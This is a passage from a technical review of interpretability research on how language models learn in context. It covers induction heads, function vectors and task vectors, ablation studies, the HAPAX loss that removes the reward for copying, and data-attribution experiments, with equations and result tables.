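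In-context learning did not decline when the matching image in the context was identical to the query, rather than another drawing of the same character. The public language models discussed above have not shown a comparable loss either, as their induction scores declined at most slightly after the initial rise. Text also has the large vocabulary and skewed frequencies that delayed fading in the image experiments. But the 2023 experiments did not include large language models, so it is unknown how far the result applies to them.

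### Several circuits for one ability

The copying tasks always include the answer in the context. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, studied a task in which the network has to infer a rule instead. There were 64 classes of item and three tasks, each with its own assignment of labels. The network saw four labelled examples from one task, then an item that normally had no match among them. It had to work out which task applied and recall the item's label in that task. A two-layer network with one attention head per layer went through three phases, each with its own circuit:

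| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | Attends to the query | Attends to the query | Query only |
| About 75% | Attends to the labels | Attends to the query | Query and labels |
| 100% | Joins each item to its label | Attends to the labels | Query and full examples |

The middle circuit works by elimination. In a simplified version with two tasks, every item has two possible labels, and no two items share a label within a task. If one of the query's possible labels already belongs to another item in the context, the answer must be the other. With $K$ items and four examples, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and the network can otherwise only guess between the two. Its expected accuracy is therefore

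$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

which is 79% for eight items and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to this circuit came very close to the predicted values. The circuit ignores which label goes with which item, so it still works when the examples' labels are shuffled. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that similar circuits might explain why language models can do well on few-shot prompts with random labels.

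With only one task, accuracy rose in a single phase. With three tasks and 128 or more classes, the middle phase disappeared, because the labels then gave too little information to be worth using. A single circuit forming in a single jump is therefore a special case, which arises when the data make only one strategy useful during training.

Accuracy can also rise smoothly, without jumps, while the circuits change abruptly. This happened in a network with two heads per layer, where one head specialised in the query alone and the other came to use the full examples. The second head's attention shifted sharply during training and for a time resembled the middle circuit. A smooth benchmark curve is therefore weak evidence that nothing abrupt happened inside the network.

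It is unclear whether large language models pass through similar phases. Minegishi and colleagues gave GPT2-XL, a 48-layer version of GPT-2, prompts with two labelled film reviews followed by a third to classify. Attention from labels to their reviews was strongest in the earlier layers, and attention from the query to the labels was stronger in the middle and later ones. That order matches the final circuit of the small network. But these measurements are averages over the heads in each layer of a fully trained model, and many other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

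## Function vectors and the heads that carry a task

In an abstractive task, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of other countries, the model has to work out the task from the examples and then recall the answer. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a few attention heads carry information about which task the examples show. They combined the outputs of these heads into a single vector, the function vector. When they added it to the model's activations, the model often performed the task without any examples.

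### Building the vector

To build the vector for capitals, Todd and colleagues took 100 prompts, each with ten correct country–capital pairs and a final country. They recorded the output $a_h(p)$ of every head $h$ at the last token of each prompt $p$, then averaged it over the set of prompts $P_t$ for task $t$:

$$\bar a_h^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p)$$

The final country varies between prompts, so averaging should remove most of the information about particular countries and keep what the prompts have in common.

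To find the heads that matter, the researchers shuffled the answers in other prompts, so that Greece might come with Beijing and China with Athens. A shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ still shows the format and the kind of answer, but not the rule. They ran the model on it, replaced one head's output with that head's average from the correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ increased:

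$$\text{score}(h, \tilde p) = f\!\left(\tilde p \mid a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t}\right)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's probability for $y$. As a hypothetical example, if Cairo's probability rises from 10% after the shuffled examples to 25% after the replacement, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt.

Averaging these scores over prompts and tasks gives each head an overall FV score. The highest-scoring heads are the FV heads, and the function vector is the sum of their average outputs:

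$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task, but the averages differ, so each task has its own vector. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, $\mathcal{A}$ contained 10 of the 448 heads. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, it contained 100 of 5,120.

Todd and colleagues then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. Averaged over six tasks, including capitals, antonyms and translation into French, accuracy rose as follows:

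| Model | Prompt | Without the vector | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures include only questions that the model answers correctly when it sees ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can restore. Results varied widely between tasks. In GPT-J with no examples, the vector for capitals reached 83%, but the vector for past tenses reached only 20%.

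The vectors also work in ordinary prose. Given "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J normally continued with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the capitals vector added, it continued with Amsterdam.

### More than a list of likely answers

A simpler explanation is that the vector makes all capital cities more probable, and the model's existing association between the Netherlands and Amsterdam makes Amsterdam the most probable of them. When Todd and colleagues converted the capitals vector directly into token probabilities, the top five were indeed Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid.

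They tested this explanation by constructing substitute vectors that favoured the same 100 top tokens by the same amounts. For capitals, the substitute reached 58% accuracy, so favouring likely answers may account for a good part of the effect. For antonyms, accuracy fell from 48% to 5%. When the substitutes matched the whole vocabulary instead, accuracy recovered to 40% for antonyms but was only 29% for capitals.

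Antonyms also show that the function vector $v$ can't be a fixed step from one word's vector to another's. If adding $v$ turned "big" into "small", adding it again would have to turn "small" back into "big". Then $2v = 0$, so $v$ would be zero.

Function vectors also have almost no effect when added in the last layers, where a vector that acted directly on the output words should still work. The vector therefore seems to specify the task, and later layers seem to do much of the computation that produces the answer.

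Some function vectors can be combined by addition and subtraction. To get a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", the researchers took the vector for giving the first country's capital, added the one for copying the last item and subtracted the one for copying the first. In GPT-J, the combined vector reached 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from examples of the combined task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. The same method failed for translation into French, with 6% accuracy compared with 45% for examples in the prompt.

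Hendel, Geva and Globerson independently reported a similar effect in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends their method, which takes the whole residual stream at the last token of a few-shot prompt, in a middle layer, and uses it to overwrite the stream at the same place in a prompt with no examples. The few-shot prompt ends with a dummy question, so the vector should not contain the answer. A task vector therefore includes everything the layers up to that one have written at that position, while a function vector includes only the average outputs of selected heads. Extracting a task vector does not reveal which heads produced it, so the comparison with induction heads relies on function vectors.

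### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Adding a function vector shows that the outputs of FV heads are enough to trigger a task. Ablating these heads tests whether the model needs them when it has real examples. Yin and Steinhardt compared FV heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They used 26 of their 45 tasks to identify FV heads and the other 19 to measure few-shot accuracy, with ten examples per prompt.

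They defined induction heads and FV heads as the top 2% of heads on the corresponding score. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. That overlap is very few heads, since 2% is about 20 heads in the 7-billion-parameter model and only one in the smallest. The two scores were still related, as FV heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on FV score.

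Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1% and 20% of each model's heads. Disabling the heads with the highest FV scores reduced few-shot accuracy the most, but disabling those with the highest induction scores also reduced it more than disabling random heads did. As they disabled more heads, the two sets overlapped more and their effects on accuracy became more similar.

They then repeated the experiment without the overlap, leaving the top 2% of FV heads in place when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still reduced it substantially. The two kinds of head had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap widened with model size.

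This comparison somewhat favours FV heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads for their attention on random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but does not remove it. The small effect of removing induction heads is therefore the more informative result. It applies to heads that perform induction but are not among the strongest FV heads. If a head does both, the experiment cannot show which function makes it useful.

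The growing importance of FV heads is also unexplained. FV scores show no clear trend with model size and are very low in Llama 2.

### Why an earlier ablation study disagreed

Crosbie and Shutova had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They disabled induction heads and found that few-shot accuracy fell significantly. Yin and Steinhardt got the same result in their first experiment, before they excluded heads that scored high on both measures. They suggest that earlier studies credited induction with effects that came from these overlapping heads. This is plausible, but they did not rerun the earlier study's tasks and models with the same exclusion.

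The choice of metric helps explain a different disagreement, with Olsson and colleagues, who measured a token-loss difference that depends more on induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot performance, so the overlap is the more relevant explanation for their result.

The choice of tasks may matter too. Yin and Steinhardt classify 32 of their 45 tasks as abstractive, which disadvantages heads that only copy. The two studies are compatible if induction heads are important for matching patterns and FV heads are more important across a broad range of tasks.

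### Heads that change roles during training

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models to see how the two kinds of head develop. Induction scores jumped near step 1,000 of 143,000. FV scores began to rise only around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and rose gradually until the end of training. These step numbers are approximate because there were so few checkpoints.

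Few-shot accuracy began to improve around the time induction heads appeared, well before FV scores rose, and kept improving throughout training. An account based only on FV heads would have to explain the early improvement. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads contribute to the initial rise and FV heads to later gains. Their ablations used fully trained models, so they cannot confirm this.

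Many heads that ended training as strong FV heads had high induction scores earlier, sometimes as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their FV scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed from an FV head to an induction head. They propose two possible explanations.

Induction may be an early version of the FV mechanism. On this conjecture, a head would first learn induction, which is simpler and gives it a useful starting point, and later replace it with an operation that works better for few-shot tasks. This fits the order of events, the one-way change and the slightly deeper position of FV heads. But some FV heads never had high induction scores, so induction is not a necessary stage for all of them.

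The other conjecture is that an FV head combines induction with another mechanism. In that case the head might never stop performing induction, and its induction score would fall only because its attention becomes more varied. This would explain why the two scores are correlated, but it does not easily explain why removing FV heads with low induction scores still hurts performance so much.

The evidence slightly favours the first conjecture, but it concerns only the order in which the scores change. A head could perform induction first and carry tasks later even if the second role doesn't depend on the first. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues came close to that test with a training run in which they discouraged copying.

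### More abstract kinds of induction

Between literal copying and carrying a task, several kinds of head look up earlier text in a more abstract way:

| Head | Where it attends | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | The token after an earlier match | That token |
| Concept induction head | The end of the next word | The word's meaning |
| Reader head | Labels of examples in the same class | The label |
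| Symbolic induction head | The last item of each example | The role of the next item |
| FV head | Mainly the example answers | The task |

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* identifies concept induction heads by looking one token ahead. Suppose a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing" and is about to copy it. A literal induction head makes "w" more probable. If a head's output at that point also makes "ax" more probable one step later, the head is probably copying the whole word.

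The researchers then disabled each kind of head in four models of about seven or eight billion parameters. Without concept induction heads, the models became worse at producing translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy word lists. Without literal induction heads, Llama 2 7B failed to copy lists of nonsense tokens but could still translate. It also tended to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat. The division was less clear in Pythia.

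In translation experiments on Llama 2 7B, concept induction heads carried the word to be translated and FV heads carried the task. The researchers took the outputs of concept induction heads as the model translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them as it translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to answer with the Chinese word for "child". When they instead transferred the outputs of FV heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model tended to translate the German word into English. But the two groups overlap, since the strongest concept induction head in each of the two Llama models was also the strongest FV head.

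Some concept induction heads in OLMo-2 7B had high literal copying scores earlier in training, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia 6.9B. The evidence that concept induction heads develop from literal induction heads is therefore weaker than the evidence that some FV heads do.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced how three models, each with three to four billion parameters, classify sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for complaints. About 20 heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class into the residual stream at that sentence's label. At an unlabelled sentence, about 90 later heads, the readers, attend to labels whose stored class matches and copy them. The readers are in effect induction heads that match on class.

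To test the readers, Gao and Gao replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class but kept its label, which made the correct answer less probable. They then took the outputs of only 20 readers from this altered prompt and inserted them into the original run. When the labels were rare or invented words, this reproduced about 60% of the drop in Qwen3-4B, 45% in Llama-3.2-3B and all of it in SmolLM3-3B. Olsson and colleagues had shown one head that matched examples by category, but they did not measure how much the model relied on it. Gao and Gao's results are causal evidence that models rely heavily on such matching, though still for a task whose answer appears in the prompt.

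No single reader was necessary. Disabling the most important one in Qwen3-4B reduced the correct label's log-probability advantage by only 0.09 nats, whereas disabling 20 reduced it by 0.74 nats on a similar test. Ordinary induction scores were also a poor guide to which heads helped. In the Llama model, disabling the 16 heads with the highest induction scores increased the correct label's advantage by about 1 nat, because those heads had been keeping the readers' attention away from the labels.

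The parts of this circuit also formed in sequence. In checkpoints of two OLMo-2 models, copying a repeated label came first. The readers then learned to attend to the start of the prompt when no label had repeated, and matching by class came last. The seven-billion-parameter model reached this last stage and learned the task, but the one-billion-parameter model did neither. Here too, literal copying formed before abstract matching, but abstract matching did not always follow.

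*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* examines a task in which the model must continue an abstract pattern. Given "fig lamp fig", "moss key moss" and "drum tin", the model should answer "drum", because each example has the form ABA. Other prompts use the form ABB. Llama 3 70B answered 95% of prompts correctly after two examples made of random tokens.

Early heads mark each token's role in the pattern. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the earlier examples to predict the next role, and later heads retrieve the token with that role in the unfinished example. A head's strength at the middle step correlated at 0.82 with its FV score but only 0.13 with its prefix-matching score.

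The researchers conclude that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are essentially the same. But they calculated the scores for both types of head on the same two patterns, ABA and ABB, and both scores measure the effect of inserting a head's output, so the high correlation between the scores does not show that the same heads would carry the task of naming capitals or translating words.

### Where a single vector falls short

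A function vector or task vector has to summarise several examples. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single example made from a weighted mixture of those in the prompt. They derive this from simplified transformers with linear attention that learn to map a vector $x$ to a vector $y$. From one example, such a network can estimate only a rank-one matrix, $W = uv^\top$.

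A rank-one matrix $uv^\top$ cannot generally map $x$ to $y$ and also $y$ back to $x$. Its output is always a multiple of $u$, so $x$ and $y$ would both have to be multiples of $u$. Then $y = cx$ for some number $c$, and mapping $x$ to $y$ and back gives $c^2x$, so $c^2 = 1$ and $y$ must be either $x$ or $-x$.

Dong and colleagues therefore predicted that task vectors would fail on two-way tasks, such as changing every letter to the opposite case. They tested this in a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, comparing task vectors with ten ordinary examples:

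| Task | Task vector, one way | Task vector, reverse | Task vector, both ways | Examples, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| English to French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 73% | 83% |

The vectors worked in each direction separately but mostly failed when a prompt mixed the two. Copying and antonyms were exceptions. Antonyms fit the theory if a model represents opposites as roughly $x$ and $-x$. This is consistent with the argument against a fixed step, since multiplying by $-1$ is not adding a constant vector.

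However, the theory cannot be literally true of the language model. A rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of the same vector, so it is poorly suited to producing different French words for different English ones. Yet the task vector reached 84%, so later layers must contribute more than the simplified network allows. The two-way failure might also have a simpler cause, such as the vector blending two opposite instructions with no way to choose between them.

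Some tasks are hard to compress into a vector for other reasons. Li and colleagues tested task vectors in Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, a vector taken after more examples restored more of the model's ability to do the task. The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models improved substantially at counting as they saw more examples, but even after 32 examples the vector restored less than half of their few-shot accuracy. Counting may require steps spread over several tokens.

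Position within the prompt also matters. Vectors from the colon just before an answer transferred well, but those from most other formatting tokens did not, even though a simple classifier could identify the task from activations throughout the prompt. Activations can therefore contain information about the task that researchers can decode but that does not make a model perform the task when they transfer it.

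### Tasks unlike those in training

A model might handle a familiar task by recognising it and an unfamiliar one by learning from the examples. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked for this difference in small transformers trained on dice rolls, linear regression and Markov chains. In the dice task, each sequence comes from one of several biased dice, and the network has to predict the next roll without being told which die produced the sequence.

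They define the task vector of die $k$ as the difference between the network's average activation after many rolls of that die and its average over all dice. After only a few rolls, the activation $h_t$ at position $t$ is approximately

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average activation at that position, $\theta_k$ is the task vector for die $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the latest roll. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are never negative and add up to one. They closely follow the probability, by Bayes' rule, that the sequence comes from each die. With three dice, the task vectors form a triangle. If the rolls so far make the dice 70%, 20% and 10% likely, the activation lies inside the triangle, nearest the first corner, and moves closer to that corner as the evidence grows.

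This resembles the memorising circuit that Gibson and colleagues found, which recognises a familiar chain and retrieves its probabilities. For an unfamiliar die or chain, none of the triangle's corners is right. But networks trained on enough different tasks could still predict well, and they used directions in activation space almost perpendicular to the triangle.

Yan and colleagues tested the separation by removing each group of directions in turn. In the Markov-chain experiment, three chains were common in training and many others were rare. Removing the directions of the common chains' task vectors eliminated all the benefit of context on those chains and made predictions worse than with no context. On new chains, it eliminated only 13% of the benefit. Removing the other group eliminated 2% of the benefit on the common chains and nearly all of it on new ones. Removing random directions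 had little effect on common or new chains.

Task vectors do not exist for every kind of sequence. In an experiment with nested brackets hidden among random tokens, the network's activations depended on the whole history of brackets, so no fixed vector per task could summarise them.

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained language models, using word tasks from the function-vector study. As examples accumulated, activations for ordinary tasks such as translation moved towards the corresponding task vector. When the researchers made a task unnatural by altering its input words or answers, the activations stayed nearly perpendicular to the space of ordinary task vectors. All the models except Gemma 3 4B showed this pattern.

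Most of the evidence for function vectors comes from familiar relations, such as countries and capitals, so these vectors may mainly help a model select something it learned in training. Learning an unfamiliar rule from a prompt might depend on other directions, and perhaps on other heads. Near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence for this separation, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular anyway. The researchers did not intervene on the pretrained models, so the causal evidence for two separate routes comes only from the small networks.

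## Whether few-shot learning depends on the induction phase change

Language models form induction heads early in training and FV heads later, and some heads change from one role to the other. We can't tell from this order whether few-shot learning needs the phase change. That depends on whether a model with no induction heads, or only weak ones, would still learn to answer Cairo for Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China.

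Disabling heads in a finished model cannot show whether few-shot learning depends on the induction phase change because, as Barez and colleagues noted, it tests only that checkpoint. If accuracy collapses without the induction heads, the model has come to rely on them, but a model that never had them might have learned the tasks some other way. If accuracy barely changes, the heads may still have been essential earlier in training, perhaps because FV heads developed from them and then took over, as Yin and Steinhardt conjectured. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to change how the model is trained.

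### Training that gives no reward for copying

Induction heads are hard to prevent. In experiments by Şahin and colleagues, models kept learning to copy as long as copying lowered the loss. The researchers first penalized the heads' attention pattern. When they measured the pattern on separate random sequences, it disappeared there but remained on ordinary text. When they measured it on the training text, it weakened, but the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. They also reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3, but a model with 160 million parameters then formed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

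They therefore changed the loss. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. A token counts towards the loss only if it and the token before it have not already appeared as a pair in the same context. In "Mrs Dursley was thin. Mrs Dursley", the second "Mrs" counts but the second "Dursley" does not, because an induction circuit could predict it from the first "Mrs Dursley". If $U$ is the set of positions that count, the loss is

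$$L = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The model still reads the excluded tokens as input but gets no training signal for predicting them.

Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models from scratch with Pythia's settings and data, one normally and one with HAPAX. Each run lasted 19,900 steps, or 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX excluded 13.2 billion (31.7%).

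In the copying test, each model received 25 random tokens, then the first 24 again, and had to predict the 25th. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% below the normal model's. Only 1 of its 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model, and that head's score rose gradually, over about 1,800 steps. The HAPAX model also did much worse on few-shot tasks with the answer in the prompt. When asked for the first of three listed words, it was right 19% of the time, compared with 95% for the normal model.

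The HAPAX model might copy badly only because it learned from a third fewer tokens. To check this, the researchers trained another model for 5,000 steps while excluding the same number of tokens at random. It copied correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the normal model at that point and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The drop therefore came from which tokens were excluded.

HAPAX penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. When a token counted in the loss follows a word that has occurred before, it always differs from every token that followed that word earlier. Copying is therefore always wrong on the counted tokens, and the model learns to avoid repetition. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token that would continue the repeated sequence, compared with two in the normal model.

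This also keeps prefix matching useful, since knowing what followed a word last time helps to rule it out, which may explain some of the prefix matching that survives. Şahin and colleagues found evidence for another cause. They took the output of an early layer with a strong previous-token head from the normal model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the same model before any training. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three highest-scoring heads were among the top five at the end of normal training. Some heads thus seem to start with a slight tendency to match. HAPAX does not stop previous-token heads from forming, because they have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a split word.

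### Abstractive tasks under HAPAX

The researchers then tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five solved examples in each prompt. On average, the HAPAX model scored only about one percentage point lower than the normal model.

Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can get it by copying. Another version of the test used only examples whose answers differed from the correct one. The normal model's average fell to 15.1%, and the HAPAX model's rose to 22.1%.

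| Kind of task (number) | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Whole sentences or passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
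| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Each average is biased towards one of the models. When the task is to label a review as positive or negative and the right answer is excluded from the examples, all five examples carry the label that is wrong for the review being tested. A model that copies labels will nearly always be wrong, while one that avoids repetition can be right without using the review. The normal model's accuracy on this task dropped from 65% to 3%, and the HAPAX model's rose from 17% to 37%. The ordinary test has the opposite bias, because it penalises a model that avoids answers it has already seen.

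The comparison is fairest on tasks with so many possible answers that excluding one makes little difference. The HAPAX model did better than the normal model on word forms and translation in both versions, and it scored 42% on naming capitals, against about 30%. Without the three sentence-level tasks, its average on the ordinary test would be 20.4%, against 18.8% for the normal model. Part of this lead may arise because the normal model sometimes repeats an answer from the examples by mistake. But a model can't produce "Cairo" just by avoiding repetition, so the HAPAX model must have learned to do the task. Both models also did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, which suggests that they used the examples rather than only recalling facts.

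The two models learned the abstractive tasks at about the same time. In two more pairs of runs with different seeds, accuracy with the answer excluded stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose in both kinds of model. The normal models' token-loss difference had already peaked by step 1,600. If the induction phase change were necessary for learning these tasks, the HAPAX models should have started improving later or not at all.

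Şahin and colleagues got a similar result in a larger test, with two 2.8-billion-parameter models trained on 52.4 billion tokens. The HAPAX model scored 25.2% and the normal one 23.0%. With the answer excluded, they scored 30.3% and 18.4%. This larger gap again partly reflects that test's bias, since the HAPAX model labelled 87% of reviews correctly when every example had the wrong label, but only 29% on the ordinary version.

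FV heads and concept induction heads still formed in the one-billion-parameter HAPAX model, and disabling the FV heads still reduced abstractive accuracy more than disabling the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. The two models did seem to differ in how they used previous-token heads, which form the first half of the induction circuit. Disabling the two strongest took the normal model's accuracy nearly to zero, whereas the HAPAX model lost accuracy more gradually as the researchers disabled more of them. Apparently the normal model's few-shot ability depended on a few previous-token heads, but a model could also learn the tasks without relying so heavily on so few.

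### How far the HAPAX result goes

The main weakness is that HAPAX reduced induction without eliminating it. Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter version, which excludes a token even if its pair only resembles an earlier one, for example when only one "National" has a space before it. This excluded 52.5% of tokens and made copying accuracy 89% lower than in the normal model. Average abstractive accuracy fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer excluded, although translation improved to 7.9%.

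The lower averages have at least two possible explanations. Abstractive learning might need some of the induction that the milder version left in place, or the model might have lost too much of its training signal. The random-exclusion control cannot distinguish between these because it matched the milder version and ran for only 5,000 steps. Running the control for the full length of training, with half of the tokens excluded, would help. Translation scores improved, and the model scored 29% on capitals, about the same as the normal model. Both results are evidence against the idea that all abstractive tasks need induction.

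Accuracy was also low. Both models translated only about one word in twenty correctly, and their accuracy on some tasks was close to zero. Şahin and colleagues acknowledge that abilities that need larger models or more complex reasoning may develop differently.

### The token-loss difference without copying

Performance on the abstractive tasks held up under HAPAX but the token-loss difference did not, which suggests that the difference does not measure few-shot learning in general. In the runs with additional seeds, the normal models' score peaked at 0.45 nats and then held at about 0.42. The HAPAX models' score stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then went negative, meaning they predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. Copying is useful for almost a third of ordinary tokens, so a model that avoids it is at a greater disadvantage as a text gets longer and repeats itself more.

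Şahin and colleagues then recomputed the score using only tokens that copying could not predict. On these tokens, the normal model showed no sudden jump, and its score did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model's. The abrupt improvement that Olsson and colleagues observed in 2022 therefore seems to have been mainly in copying. Models also learn to use context in other ways, but this learning is gradual and is not visible in the usual average.

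### Speeding up induction heads

Researchers can also push in the other direction, by making induction heads form sooner and checking whether in-context learning improves with them. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this by estimating how much each training text helps a particular head to develop. For a text $z$, the estimate is

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

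where $L(z)$ is the loss on the text, $f$ is the head's score on a test of induction, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The gradients cover only the head's own weights. A positive value means that giving the text more weight in training should raise the head's score.

They then retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, through the period when induction heads form. Duplicating the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form sooner, and removing those texts made them form later. The same changes to randomly chosen texts had almost no effect. Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, including LaTeX, XML and strings of meaningless repeated characters.

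The influential texts occurred evenly throughout the window. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced those from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential texts from earlier or later in the window, and these also worked better than random texts. Induction scores kept rising even when the researchers removed 95% of the texts. The arrival of a special text therefore does not trigger the phase change, which fits theories in which a circuit develops slowly before its effect becomes visible. The heads eventually reached similar scores whichever texts the researchers changed, so the intervention shifted the timing of the phase change but did not prevent it.

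In-context learning improved when induction heads formed sooner and worsened when they formed later. However, Chen and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia text by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the average over the first 50, and did not test few-shot accuracy. They describe the result as direct causal evidence for the link that Olsson and colleagues proposed. It is good evidence that learning to copy improves this kind of score, but the score depends so heavily on copying that it would probably have changed in the same way even if induction heads contributed nothing to abstractive tasks. Chen and colleagues also accept that there may be hidden confounders. For example, repetitive text could train other components that use repetition.

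### More induction without better few-shot learning

If stronger induction heads improve few-shot learning, extra training on copying should improve it too. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed snippets into natural training text, each made of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. In one variant the second 20 tokens were in reverse order, and in another the direction was random. At first, half of the natural texts came with a snippet, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. They trained a comparison model on natural text alone, using the same total computation.

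On 14 standard benchmarks, the snippets made almost no difference. On 19 simple few-shot tasks taken from the function-vector study, results were mixed in the two smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly ahead at one billion parameters. Sabry and Belz then disabled the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores, or as many random heads:

| Training text (1 billion parameters) | Few-shot accuracy | Change without induction heads | Change without random heads |
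|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 20.0% | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With forward copies | 15.2% | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With backward copies | 14.7% | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both | 14.9% | −8.7% | −4.0% |

The changes are relative to each model's own accuracy, so the natural-text model's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can make induction activity more visible without making the model depend on it. In their view, training on the snippets spread induction over several redundant heads, while training on natural text produced a few heads that the model depended on more.

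The conclusion is reasonable, but the largest models are a weak example of it. At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and more widely. At one billion parameters, where the difference in few-shot accuracy was clearest, the snippets did not clearly strengthen induction. The natural-text model had earlier and stronger peaks, and 12 heads with positive scores compared with 6 in the best snippet model.

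Much of the accuracy gap also has little to do with the disabled heads. Based on the percentages in the table, the natural-text model would still score about 16% without its top induction heads, and the other three about 13% to 14%. The snippets took the place of natural text, which is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. The snippet models were worse at predicting ordinary text at every size, and Sabry and Belz mention this displacement as a possible cause. Ten of the 19 tasks also involve picking an item from a list in the prompt, so the average is a rather poor measure of abstractive learning. Unlike Yin and Steinhardt's ablation, this one did not spare heads that might also be FV heads.

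### Copied layers and stronger reliance on induction

A model's architecture can also change how much it depends on induction. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary 36-layer model with about three billion parameters. The second, a "grown" model, started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating four layers from its middle. The third, a "looped" model, passed its input through one block of eight layers twice.

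Growing a model by copying its layers also copies its induction heads. Ten of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads came from two heads in the original four-layer network. The grown model finished with higher prefix-matching scores but lower FV scores than the ordinary model, and still did better on a set of 19 few-shot tasks.

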